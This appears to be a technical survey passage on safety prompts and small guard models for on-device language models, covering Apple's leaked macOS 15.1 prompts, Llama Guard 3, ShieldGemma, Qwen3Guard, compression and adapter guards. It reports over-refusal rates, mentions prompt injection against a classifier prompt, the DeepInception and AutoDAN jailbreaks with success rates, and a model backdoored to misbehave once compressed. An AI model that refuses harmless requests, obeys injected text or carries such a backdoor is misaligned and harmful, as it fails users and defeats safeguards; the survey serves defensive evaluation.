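- *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) covers tasks in which models use software tools. A safety prompt raised the share of safe behaviour from 5.7% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 23.6% to 60.6% for a Llama with 70 billion parameters.
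- *Jais 2* (2026) reports that a safety prompt reduced unsafe answers in Arabic for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and that the larger one made better use of it.

The last two results suggest that small models benefit less from safety prompts. But with the safety prompt, Qwen3-4B behaved safely in 68.9% of the tool-using tasks, more often than the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so a model's training can matter more than its size.

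Refusals of harmless requests are just as hard to predict. Self-Reminder, a common method, puts a reminder to be responsible before and after the user's text. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that over-refusal under this method varied strongly between models and between sets of questions. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL, a model that also reads images, refused 43.7% of harmless questions in one test set when given a safety prompt. A developer has little choice but to test the exact wording on the exact model, with both harmless and harmful requests.

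### The prompt files in macOS 15.1

In August 2024, a Reddit user found what looked like Apple's system prompts in a folder of the first macOS 15.1 beta. Willison (2024) published two of them in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*. One contained instructions for drafting an email reply of at most 50 words that incorporated the user's answers to some questions. It ended with "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information."

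Many readers found this instruction funny, since a model generally has no reliable way to detect when it invents a fact. Willison first took the files as a sign that Apple was using prompts instead of adapters for such tasks, then corrected himself, noting that an adapter can be trained to work with one particular prompt. If Apple did this, the wording would also have served as a cue that the adapter was trained to respond to. The files don't show whether the instruction reduced errors. In its 2025 talk, Apple advised developers to avoid relying on the model for facts and to put verified information in the prompt, which gives little reason to think an instruction had solved the problem.

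The other prompt appeared to belong to a safety filter for image generation. It instructed the model to classify a user's image request by writing "Safe" or "Unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, listing the violated categories on the second. The twelve categories included drugs, gore, self-harm and weapons. A prompt like this can turn a general language model into a classifier, much as some guard models take their policy as text. If the language model is already in the device's memory, the check requires little more than processing the prompt and generating a few words.

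This approach is vulnerable because the model reads the request it is inspecting, and that request can contain instructions about how to classify it. Willison thought the prompts looked "pretty susceptible" to this kind of attack and expected people to trick the image filter easily. He based this on reading the files without testing them, and the final product also had other safeguards. The discovery does show that a prompt stored on the user's own computer is unlikely to stay secret, so anyone looking for a way around the rules can start by reading them.

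### Apple's advice on instructions

Apple gives app developers separate places for instructions, which are the system prompt, and prompts, which can contain user input. Safety rules belong in the instructions, but user input and other untrusted content should never go there. If a mail app put an incoming message in the instructions, the sender would gain the developer's authority over the model. In the prompt, the message can still mislead the model, but it has lower priority than the instructions.

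The talk describes three ways of handling user input in the prompt. An app can pass the text on unchanged, as a chatbot does, which is the most flexible option and the riskiest. It can insert the text into a sentence the developer wrote, such as a request for a story about whatever the user typed. Or it can let the user choose from a list of ready-made prompts, which gives the developer complete control over what the model is asked. In an app that writes bedtime stories, offering a list of twenty subjects may well prevent more problems than adding another paragraph of safety instructions.

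Apple also says its model works best with one specific task, stated as a clear command, and fewer than five examples. Writing "DO NOT" in capital letters works well for preventing unwanted output. These tips reflect how Apple trained this model and may not work for other models. They may also stop working on the same device, because Apple updates the model separately from the apps that use it. Apple therefore recommends that developers keep a set of ordinary and risky test prompts and rerun them whenever the instructions or the model changes.

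## How a guard model classifies a prompt or a response

A very small language model is a poor classifier when it is prompted but not fine-tuned. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) gave an untuned Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters a safety policy and had it choose between "safe" and "unsafe". It missed 87% of the harmful requests in Aegis 2.0, a labelled collection of prompts and responses published by Nvidia. A version fine-tuned on about 464,000 labelled examples missed 21%. The two tests also used different prompts, but the fine-tuning probably accounts for most of the improvement.

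Most guard models are language models with this kind of extra training. Two well-known families, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, were released in 2024. They differ in how the question is posed to the model and in the form of the verdict.

### Llama Guard 3: a list of categories and a written verdict

Llama Guard 3-1B is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters. To use it, an app fills in a template from Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. The finished text contains, in order:

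1. an instruction to look for unsafe content in the messages of one speaker, either "User" or "Agent" (the generator);
2. a numbered list of unsafe categories;
3. the conversation so far;
4. an instruction to assess only that speaker's last message and to write the verdict in a fixed format.

The harm taxonomy comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and has 13 categories, coded S1 to S13. They are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, defamation, specialised advice (financial, medical or legal), privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content and elections.

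If the message is harmless, the guard outputs "safe". Otherwise it outputs "unsafe" on the first line and the codes of the violated categories on the second, such as "S1,S9" for a message about a violent crime with a chemical weapon. The app needs only the first line to decide whether to block the message, but it could use the codes to respond differently to different harms, for example by showing a helpline number for S11 (self-harm) and a generic error message for S9.

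For an input check, the conversation given to the guard model must end with the user's message. For an output check, it must include both the request and the answer, because the same answer can be harmless or dangerous depending on the request. For example, "Use about twice as much" could refer to sugar in a cake or to a sedative.

Meta fine-tuned the guard on filled-in templates paired with the correct verdicts. According to a copy of the model card on Hugging Face, Meta took the English prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had Llama 2 and Llama 3 models answer them. It added human and synthetic conversations in other languages. It also included harmless requests that language models tend to refuse, to reduce false positives.

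On Meta's own English test, Llama Guard 3-1B has an F1 of 0.899 and a false positive rate of 9.0%. The version with 8 billion parameters does better, at 0.939 and 4.0%. The gap is much larger in Hindi, where the small guard's F1 is 0.680 and the large one's is 0.871. In Italian the small guard has the higher F1, 0.897 against 0.873, but it flags 11.1% of harmless items and the large one flags 3.8%. (Meta also made a compressed version for phones.)

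Some of the 13 categories, such as defamation and false voting information, are hard for any guard model because recognising them requires knowledge of the relevant facts. A model with 1 billion parameters stores few of these facts and can't look them up. Meta also warns that text in the conversation may manipulate the guard, the same weakness Willison saw in Apple's image filter.

### ShieldGemma: one policy and one token

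*ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's guard models, which have 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters. They check text against one policy at a time. The prompt contains the user's message, or the message and the response, followed by a single rule such as a ban on hate speech. It then instructs the guard to state whether the text violates that rule, starting with "Yes" or "No".

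The software doesn't need to wait for a written answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the software can read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" after one pass over the prompt. It turns them into a score:

score = [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α] / [exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α]

LL(Yes) and LL(No) are the log-likelihoods of "Yes" and "No", which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a violation is more likely.

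T is the temperature. A value above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a value below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. If α is 0, changing T never changes how texts rank by score under a single policy, so T matters only when the threshold stays fixed.

α makes the score more cautious when the model gives little probability to either answer. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.04 and "No" 0.01, with the rest going to other tokens. With T = 1 and α = 0 the score is 0.80, which looks confident. With α = 0.1 it is 0.14/0.25 = 0.56. If the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the same α would lower the score only from 0.80 to 0.75.

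Zeng and colleagues used α = 0 and T = 1 in their tests. Suppose a message then gets log-likelihoods of about −0.9 for "Yes" and −0.5 for "No". The score is

exp(−0.9) / [exp(−0.9) + exp(−0.5)] = 1 / (1 + exp(0.4)) ≈ 0.40

Given the same guard output, an app with a threshold of 0.3 would block this message, and an app with a threshold of 0.5 would let it pass. A homework app for children could reasonably use the lower threshold, and an app for crime novelists the higher one.

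To get an overall verdict, the software repeats the question for each policy and takes the highest score. A text that scores 0.40 for hate speech and 0.10 for dangerous content gets an overall score of 0.40. Scoring each policy separately lets the developer see which one caused a block and set a different threshold for each, but every extra policy requires another query. In Oblakov and colleagues' tests, the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma took about 200 milliseconds per item and Llama Guard 3-1B took about 20. The repeated queries probably explain much of that difference.

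Zeng and colleagues advise developers to use ShieldGemma only for these scores and never as a chatbot. The model can still write text on any subject, but it has no safety-tuning for conversation.

### ShieldGemma's training data and the effect of size

Real conversations contain few harmful examples and raise privacy problems, so Google generated most of its training data. It started with four kinds of harm (hate, dangerous content, sexual content and harassment). A language model listed topics for each, along with formats such as emails and tweets, and then wrote requests that combined a harm, a topic and a format. For example, it combined hate speech, chefs and a workplace report into a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. Google made 50,000 user messages this way and 50,000 pairs of messages and answers.

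They then had one model criticise batches of examples and another write harder or more varied ones, which added 20,000 examples. Another 14,000 came from the Anthropic dataset that Meta also used.

Labelling all 134,000 texts by hand would have been expensive, so the researchers selected 15,000. They grouped similar texts and favoured those that an earlier Gemma model had given a probability of violation near 0.5, since a model learns little from examples it already classifies with confidence. They also kept some high-confidence examples in case the earlier model had misclassified them. Three people labelled each selected text, and the researchers kept the majority label. They used 10,500 texts for training and 4,500 for testing.

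To reduce bias, they also copied training examples, swapped identity terms such as nationalities, and kept the original labels. People checked the copies and removed bad ones. The researchers concede that swapping identity terms can still change the guard model's classification.

The table shows each model size's best F1 on four tests. ToxicChat contains messages from real users to a chatbot, and OpenAI Moderation contains 1,680 texts from the web. The other two are Google's own.

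| | ShieldGemma 2B | ShieldGemma 9B | ShieldGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's prompts | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.830 |
| Google's responses | 0.743 | 0.753 | 0.758 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.812 | 0.821 | 0.805 |
| ToxicChat | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.729 |

A model more than thirteen times as large as the smallest one scores 0.025 higher on ToxicChat and 0.007 lower on OpenAI Moderation. The 9-billion-parameter model scores lower than the smallest on ToxicChat. So for English text, a larger guard seems a poor use of a phone's memory. But Zeng and colleagues found that the larger models handled new kinds of harm and new styles of text slightly better.

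These scores are optimistic because the researchers tried different thresholds on the test data and reported the best result, the "optimal" F1 score. A developer has to choose a threshold before seeing what users will write.

### Qwen3Guard: a third label and checks during the answer

The Qwen team at Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in 2025, in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It adds a third label, "controversial", for content that some apps would allow and others would forbid. An app can treat these cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

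People rarely agree on which texts are controversial, so the researchers used disagreement between guard models to identify them. They split their training data in half and trained two guards on each half, one lenient and one severe, by changing the proportion of safe and unsafe examples. They then applied each pair of guards to the other half and labeled a text "controversial" when the two verdicts conflicted. The full training set had over 1.19 million examples, more than a hundred times as many as ShieldGemma's.

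The choice of mode can change the guard's score considerably, and the better mode depends on the test. On ToxicChat, the 0.6-billion-parameter guard has an F1 of 0.651 in strict mode and 0.777 in loose mode. On the first version of Aegis, its F1 is 0.908 in strict mode and 0.769 in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the guard an average of 0.881 over seven English prompt tests, but this uses the better mode for each test. With either mode alone, the average is about 0.847. An app has to pick one mode for all its users, so the lower figure is more realistic.

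Size again makes little difference in English. By the same generous method, the average rises only from 0.881 for the smallest guard to 0.900 for the largest. On RTP-LX, which contains prompts in about 40 languages, it rises from 0.748 to 0.850. Together with Llama Guard's results in Hindi, this suggests that smaller guards are less accurate mainly outside English. A phone maker that sells worldwide therefore has more reason to want a large guard than the English scores alone suggest.

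Qwen3Guard comes in two versions at each size. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a complete message and then writes its verdict as text, like Llama Guard. Qwen3Guard-Stream adds classification layers to the language model and labels an answer token by token while the generator is still writing it. To avoid reacting to one stray token, the software flags an answer only when two tokens in a row are labeled unsafe or controversial.

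To train the streaming version, the researchers needed to know where each harmful answer first became harmful. They cut the answer off after each token and had several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, and a large model also judged the fragment unsafe on its own, they marked the fragment's last token and all later ones as harmful. The second condition was necessary because language models sometimes continue an innocent opening in a harmful way.

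People marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers. In nearly 86% of them, the streaming guard first flagged the answer within that sentence. The guard therefore usually stops an answer soon after it turns harmful, though the user may already have read part of the harmful sentence.

Streaming also saves computation. If an app sends a growing answer to Qwen3Guard-Gen after every 32 tokens, the guard has to reread everything so far. For a 320-token answer, it reads 1,760 tokens in total, while the streaming version reads 320. The smallest guard is less accurate when streaming, with average F1 falling from 0.820 to 0.792 on English responses and from 0.748 to 0.644 on the RTP-LX prompts.

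### Small guards in 2026

Oblakov and colleagues tested 35 guards with the same software in 2026. The table shows F1 scores for some of them, including the researchers' own HiveTraceGuard-Pro.

| Guard | Parameters (billions) | Aegis 2.0 prompts | Aegis 2.0 responses | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 1 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 8 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
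| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-0.6B | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SingGuard-2B | 2 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Shieldstral | 3 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

On these tests, newer guards with 0.6 billion parameters clearly beat Meta's 2024 guard with 8 billion. In the researchers' overall ranking across 19 groups of tests, Llama Guard 3-1B came 19th, the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma 23rd and the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma 24th. The guard opir-multitask-multilang, with 0.3 billion parameters, finished ahead of Llama Guard 3-8B. Three of the 19 groups were the researchers' own tests and favoured their own guard, but that hardly affects how the other guards compare with each other.

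HiveTraceGuard-Pro writes a single token, "safe" or "unsafe", and performs best in Russian. Across all the tests, it missed 15.6% of harmful items and flagged 26.8% of harmless ones. On the researchers' Russian test, it missed 4.1% of harmful requests in their original wording and 30.7% after an informal rewrite. On a set of role-play answers that the researchers held back until the end, it flagged 40 of the 71 safe ones, including 22 refusals. The researchers showed it each answer without the request, which may have contributed to these errors.

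*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same method as ShieldGemma. The guard answers one yes-or-no question about a text, and its score is ShieldGemma's with α = 0, T = 1 and a threshold of 0.5. The main change is a larger training set of 54.1 million examples. Many texts appear in two examples with different questions. For example, a text about setting a house on fire is paired with a question about physical violence, where the right answer is yes, and with one about a neighbouring category, where it is no. This teaches the guard to apply each question's meaning instead of flagging anything unpleasant, which also helps when developers write their own questions. The guard's average F1 on text is 0.849, the same as a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI guard's.

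LeanGuard, with 395 million parameters, is the smallest of the strong English guards. Na (2026, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*) built it from an encoder, a network that reads a whole text at once and outputs labels without generating text. Its average F1 is 0.829. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before the verdict, scores 0.821 with 1 billion parameters and 0.825 with 3 billion, using roughly a hundred times the computation.

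Na also tested whether reasoning helps. The same 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on the same data, scored 0.814 both with and without it. When Na regenerated GuardReasoner's reasoning several times, the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5% of inputs, so the verdict was apparently fixed before the reasoning began. Because every generated token uses time and battery on a phone, these results are a good reason to prefer guards that answer immediately.

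Na also reports results with thresholds set so that each guard flagged only 1% of harmless items. LeanGuard then caught 44.8% of harmful items and GuardReasoner caught 10.1%. A developer who can accept only that many false alarms would miss more than half of the harmful content even with LeanGuard, despite its F1 of 0.829.

Specialised guards can do better than general ones in their own area. *CHILLGuard* (2026) reports that a Chinese guard with 1.7 billion parameters achieved an average F1 of 0.822 on one group of harms in the paper's own test. The smallest Qwen3Guard scored 0.764 in strict mode and 0.491 in loose mode on the same group.

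### Why scores from different guards are hard to compare

Each guard model enforces a particular policy, which may differ from the policy used to label a test set. For example, an answer that recommends a dose of medicine falls under specialised advice in Llama Guard's taxonomy but under none of ShieldGemma's six policies. Swearing violates ShieldGemma's policy on profanity but fits none of Llama Guard's 13 categories.

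A guard can therefore lose points for correctly applying its own policy. For example, a hypothetical test might contain 100 texts labeled harmful and 100 labeled harmless. If 20 of the "harmful" texts contain only swearing, which the guard's policy permits, and 10 of the "harmless" ones contain medical advice, which it forbids, a guard that applies this policy without error will have a recall of 80%, a precision of 89% and an F1 of 0.84. That is about the average score of the best small guards, so differences of 0.02 or 0.03 between them may reflect their policies more than their ability to classify.

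*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter guard on three datasets in turn and measured F1 on prompts from all three. One of them, WildGuard, contains ordinary and adversarial prompts.

| Training data | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuard test | ToxicChat test |
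|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.880 | 0.829 | 0.704 |
| WildGuard | 0.823 | 0.889 | 0.693 |
| ToxicChat | 0.794 | 0.738 | 0.837 |

Each version scores highest on the test labelled the same way as its training data. Switching the training data changes the ToxicChat score by 0.14, far more than the difference between ShieldGemma's three sizes. Some of this change could come from training on prompts in a similar style, as well as from the labelling policy.

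ShieldGemma performs poorly when the labels follow a taxonomy other than its own. *CourtGuard* (2026) tested it on jailbreak attacks that people had labelled under the MLCommons policy. The F1 scores were 0.240, 0.056 and 0.437 for the models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, while Llama Guard 3, whose categories come from MLCommons, scored 0.600. The attacks were probably also unlike anything in ShieldGemma's training data, so the difference in policy is unlikely to fully explain its low scores.

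Even the labels within one test can be debatable. CourtGuard, which describes a system where large models debate a text with reference to a written policy, lists several cases as mislabelled. In one, a model explained how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs, and the answer was labelled safe in the dataset. CourtGuard calls this an error because MLCommons forbids harmful misinformation, but the label would be defensible under ShieldGemma's six policies.

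The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* finds more disagreement over prompts than over responses. It suggests that some test makers accept a doubtful prompt because the generator may still answer it well, while others want to block it before it reaches the generator. This matters for on-device systems because only the first approach lets a safety-tuned generator handle a sensitive question carefully.

Researchers also run the same test in different ways. On ToxicChat, the smallest Qwen3Guard scores 0.777 or 0.651 in its makers' report, depending on the mode, and 0.549 in Oblakov and colleagues' tests. Llama Guard 3-8B scores 0.538 in the Qwen3Guard report and 0.299 in Oblakov and colleagues' tests. One likely cause is that researchers select different examples. Google's researchers describe ToxicChat as having about 10,000, Oblakov and colleagues scored 5,083, and Calvi and colleagues used 2,853.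 The prompt format and the way the software reads each verdict can also change the score.

A few more errors lower F1 considerably when a test contains few harmful items. Oblakov and colleagues ran HiveTraceGuard-Pro with two pieces of software on the same 945 responses, of which only 61 were harmful. The second run produced 15 more false alarms and one more miss, which lowered F1 from 0.756 to 0.671.

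Even a useless guard can get a high score. On XSafety, a multilingual test, three guards in the same study scored between 0.717 and 0.960, above all the others, but they flagged at least 97.5% of the harmless prompts. Some tests contain no harmless prompts, so a guard that blocks everything gets a perfect score.

A guard's accuracy also depends on the threshold that separates safe scores from unsafe ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that a Qwen3Guard model ranked harmful texts above harmless ones better than any other guard it tested, but that its average F1 was 0.828, behind WildGuard's 0.848. The model's threshold was wrong for those tests. A developer can correct that in minutes, without the retraining needed to fix a guard that ranks texts badly.

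Comparisons of guard models, like comparisons of over-refusal rates, are safest within a single study that reports false positive rates beside F1. Before choosing a model, a developer should also test the candidates on a few hundred labelled messages like those the app will receive. The developer will probably have to write these or collect them from volunteers.

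## Fitting a guard model onto a phone

Llama Guard 3-1B takes up 2.8 GB in its original form, nearly four times as much as a generator with 3 billion weights stored at 2 bits each. Developers can compress a guard this large, replace it with a much smaller classifier, or run it on the generator's own weights.

### Compressing Llama Guard

Fedorov and colleagues at Meta made a compressed version called Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4. They started from the same Llama 3.2 model as the original guard and shrank it before and during its training.

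| Step | Size afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting model, 16 bits per weight | 2.8 GB |
| Cut 16 layers to 12 and their hidden width from 8,192 to 6,400 | 2.1 GB |
| Store the linear layers at 4 bits per weight | 0.9 GB |
| Store the input embeddings at 4 bits per weight | 0.5 GB |
| Cut the output vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to 20 | 0.44 GB |

To choose which layers to remove, the researchers compared the vectors entering and leaving each one. If the two point in nearly the same direction, the layer changes little and the model can probably do without it. (The paper recommends cutting layers with low similarity, which is backwards and presumably a slip.) Within the remaining layers, they kept the hidden units with the largest average squared activation.

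The next two steps reduce the precision of the weights. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 different values. For each group of 256 weights θ in the linear layers, the software sets a step size s from the largest weight in the group and stores every weight as a whole number of steps:

stored number = clip(round(θ / s), −8, 7), where s = max|θ| / 7.5

If the largest weight in a group is 0.15, the step size s is 0.02. A weight of 0.047 is then 2.35 steps, so the software stores it as 2 and uses it as 0.04. The researchers applied this rounding during training so the model could adapt to the errors. The embeddings, which turn each input token into a vector, made up 23% of the pruned model's weights. They needed no such training because rounding them hardly affected accuracy.

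The last reduction shrinks the output layer and works only for a guard model. A chat model has to score every token in its vocabulary, but Llama Guard's verdicts use only "safe", "unsafe", the numbers 1 to 14 and four formatting tokens. Removing the outputs for all other tokens reduced the layer from 262.6 million weights to about 41,000.

Fedorov and colleagues also used distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's output probabilities. Distilling from an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard raised F1 by 1.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning, without changing the small model's size.

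On a Motorola Razr, using only the phone's main processor, the guard produced its first token within 2.5 seconds and then at least 30 tokens a second. The wait for the first token accounts for most of the delay, because a verdict of "unsafe" with one category code adds only about a tenth of a second. The researchers don't give the length of the prompt they timed, and a long conversation would take longer to process.

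### Accuracy after compression

The table compares the original and compressed guards on Meta's own tests.

| | F1: original | F1: compressed | False positive rate: original | False positive rate: compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 | 0.904 | 9.0% | 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 | 0.873 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| German | 0.851 | 0.847 | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Hindi | 0.815 | 0.782 | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 | 0.833 | 8.3% | 12.1% |
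| Italian | 0.897 | 0.897 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 | 0.844 | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| Spanish | 0.840 | 0.855 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Vietnamese | 0.819 | 0.825 | 9.9% | 13.0% |

Fedorov and colleagues write that the compressed guard matches or beats the original's F1 in five of the eight languages other than English. By their figures, it does so in four: Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Vietnamese. They may have counted German, where the difference is only 0.004, as a tie. Elsewhere they wrongly claim that both F1 and the false positive rate are better in five of the eight, since the false positive rate improves in none and gets worse in six.

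For users, the change in false positives could matter more than F1. The compressed guard flags harmless German messages more than twice as often as the original does, and harmless French ones six times as often. German F1 doesn't reflect this, probably because the guard also catches more harmful text. A phone maker could raise the threshold for German, but would first have to notice the problem, which doesn't appear in the English results.

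The paper doesn't show which step caused these changes. Rounding alone may do little damage, at least in English. litert-community's *Shieldstral-1.0-3B*, a model page on Hugging Face, describes a version of the Shieldstral guard converted for phones. On 200 texts from the OpenAI Moderation test, F1 was 0.850 at full precision and 0.857 or 0.862 at 4 bits, depending on the processor. The 4-bit versions changed the verdict on four or five texts, all borderline. Moving the guard from the main processor to the graphics processor shifted its scores more than going from 8 bits to 4 did, so developers should set the threshold on the hardware they will use.

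### A small classifier for prompts

*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) uses a fine-tuned version of ELECTRA, a small encoder like LeanGuard, to label each prompt as answerable or not. If the label is "not answerable", the app shows a stock refusal without starting the generator.

For training data, the researchers took 61 categories of harm from an existing taxonomy. For each category, they had GPT-4o list 20 questions it could answer and 20 it could not, 2,440 in all. ELECTRA labelled 97.75% of the 488 test questions correctly, making 11 mistakes. A much simpler network trained from scratch reached 93.4%, so the two kinds of question must be fairly easy to tell apart. GPT-4o may have written them in noticeably different styles.

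The check took about 135 milliseconds on average across a OnePlus 12, a Google Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21. The slowest single check, on the Pixel, took nearly half a second.

Nakka and colleagues then tested seven generators with 1.9 to 3.8 billion parameters, with and without the filter. They sent harmful requests directly and through two jailbreaks: DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, and AutoDAN, which searches automatically for wording that gets the model to comply. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to the 120 requests in the larger of their two collections.

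| | Direct: alone | Direct: filtered | DeepInception: alone | DeepInception: filtered | AutoDAN: alone | AutoDAN: filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 13.3 | 0.8 | 63.3 | 0 | 32.5 | 10.8 |
| Phi-2 | 84.2 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 0 | 95.8 | 17.5 |
| RedPajama | 93.3 | 2.5 | 99.2 | 0 | 98.3 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 89.2 | 0 | 24.2 | 7.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 5.8 | 0 | 52.5 | 0 | 22.5 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 14.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
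| InternLM 2.5 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 96.7 | 0 | 96.7 | 18.3 |

Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM 2.5 refused so few requests that, with the filter, they come close to the pure design. The filter removed most of their unsafe answers, but AutoDAN attacks still succeeded about one time in six, compared with one in sixty for Phi-3.5. On AdvBench, the smaller collection, the filter let through 12% of direct requests and all three generators gave unsafe answers to 12%, so they apparently answered every request that reached them. With the same filter, the other four generators gave no unsafe answers to these requests.

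The percentages are less certain, because the researchers classified answers as safe or unsafe by searching for typical refusal phrases. This method counts an answer as safe if it opens with an apology and then gives the instructions anyway, as the small Qwen model did with the fake banking site. It also counts nonsense, or a refusal in unusual words, as unsafe. DeepInception asks for a story, and a weak model could easily write one that contains neither a refusal nor anything dangerous. Some of the very high rates of unsafe answers without the filter may therefore be exaggerated.

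Both collections contain only harmful requests, so these results don't show how often the filter would block ordinary ones. The filter scored perfectly against DeepInception, but if it did so by learning to reject that style of nested fiction, it may also reject a child's request for a story within a story. It also checks only prompts, so it can't stop a generator from giving a harmful answer to an innocent question.

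### Running the guard on the generator's weights

The generator already has most of the language ability that a guard needs. Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Guard*, therefore added a guard to a generator as an adapter. Wherever the adapter applies, it replaces a weight matrix W with

W + (α / r) A B

where A and B are two narrow matrices, r is their shared inner dimension and α is a fixed scaling number. The researchers used r = 32. For a W with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, A and B together contain 131,072 weights, about 3% as many as W.

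The software switches the adapter on to check a message and gets a safety score from a small extra output layer. Switching the adapter off to write an answer restores the original generator exactly, so the generator loses no ability. The phone also doesn't have to hold a second language model.

The researchers trained the adapter on BeaverTails, a collection of labelled requests and answers, and also tested it on OpenAI Moderation.

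| | Extra weights | BeaverTails: F1 | BeaverTails: false positive rate | OpenAI Moderation: F1 | OpenAI Moderation: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.2 1B | 3 million | 0.87 | 16% | 0.65 | 52% |
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.2 3B | 9 million | 0.86 | 11% | 0.63 | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 1 billion | 0.65 | 3% | 0.80 | 34% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 8 billion | 0.68 | 3% | 0.83 | 17% |

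The BeaverTails test favors the adapters because they, unlike Llama Guard 3, were trained on examples from that dataset. On the unfamiliar test, they flag about half of all harmless texts. Elesedy and colleagues attribute this to BeaverTails, which labels relatively mild content as unsafe, and suggest training on other data. The poor result may therefore be due more to the training data than to the adapter.

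Methods that needed even fewer resources did worse. Training only the extra output layer of the 1-billion-parameter model, with no adapter, gave an F1 of 0.83 on BeaverTails but more than doubled the false positive rate to 38%. Asking the generator itself whether an exchange was harmful was useless, as the 3-billion-parameter model flagged 99% of both harmful and harmless exchanges.

An ordinary adapter saves memory but not time. A language model keeps a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the same text twice. LoRA-Guard's adapter changes how the model calculates the cached values, so the guard can't use the generator's cache and has to process the whole conversation itself.

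*Activated LoRA* (2025) solves this with an adapter that affects only the tokens after the point where the software switches it on, so the generator's cache can be reused for everything before that point. With 1,000 tokens in the cache and 20 new ones, the work before the adapter's first output token is roughly proportional to 1,000 × 20 = 20,000, compared with 1,020², or about a million, for an ordinary adapter. A guard built this way could produce its result almost as soon as the generator finishes. But the phone's software would have to support it. According to *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025), even vLLM, a program for running models on servers, keeps each adapter's cache separate by default.

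*Run One, Get Two* (2026) describes a guard that runs alongside the generator, shares its weights and cache, and checks each token. While a model generates text, the processor spends much of the time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, so a second calculation with those weights adds little delay. By contrast, Qwen3Guard's streaming version needs its own weights and cache.

Sharing weights with the generator also loses many of the advantages of a separate guard. Only someone with access to the generator's weights can build the adapter, and each new version of the generator will probably need a new adapter. LoRA-Guard's categories are also fixed, so changing the taxonomy requires more training.

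The greatest drawback of building a guard on the model's own weights may be that the guard is no longer independent of the model. Nakka and colleagues warn that someone could publish a small model that behaves well until a user compresses it for a phone, and then answers harmful requests. A separate filter would still work with that model, but a guard built on its weights might not. Even if nobody has tampered with the model, wording that confuses it when it answers could also confuse it when it acts as a guard. Two layers of Apple's Swiss cheese approach would then fail on the same prompt. Elesedy and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

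### A memory budget

A generator with 3 billion weights at 2 bits each needs 3 billion × 2 / 8 = 750 million bytes, or 0.75 GB. The table shows how much different guards would add.

| Guard | Extra memory for weights | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard adapter, 9 million weights at 16 bits | 0.018 GB | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 0.44 GB | 59% |
| Shieldstral at 4 bits | 2.4 GB | 315% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B, uncompressed | 2.8 GB | 373% |

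Even after Meta's compression, the guard increases the system's size by more than half. At 2 bits per weight, its 0.44 GB would hold another 1.76 billion generator weights. The adapter takes almost no space by comparison, but Elesedy and colleagues ran their models at 16 bits. A developer would probably have to train the adapter on the 2-bit generator, and nobody seems to have published how well that works.

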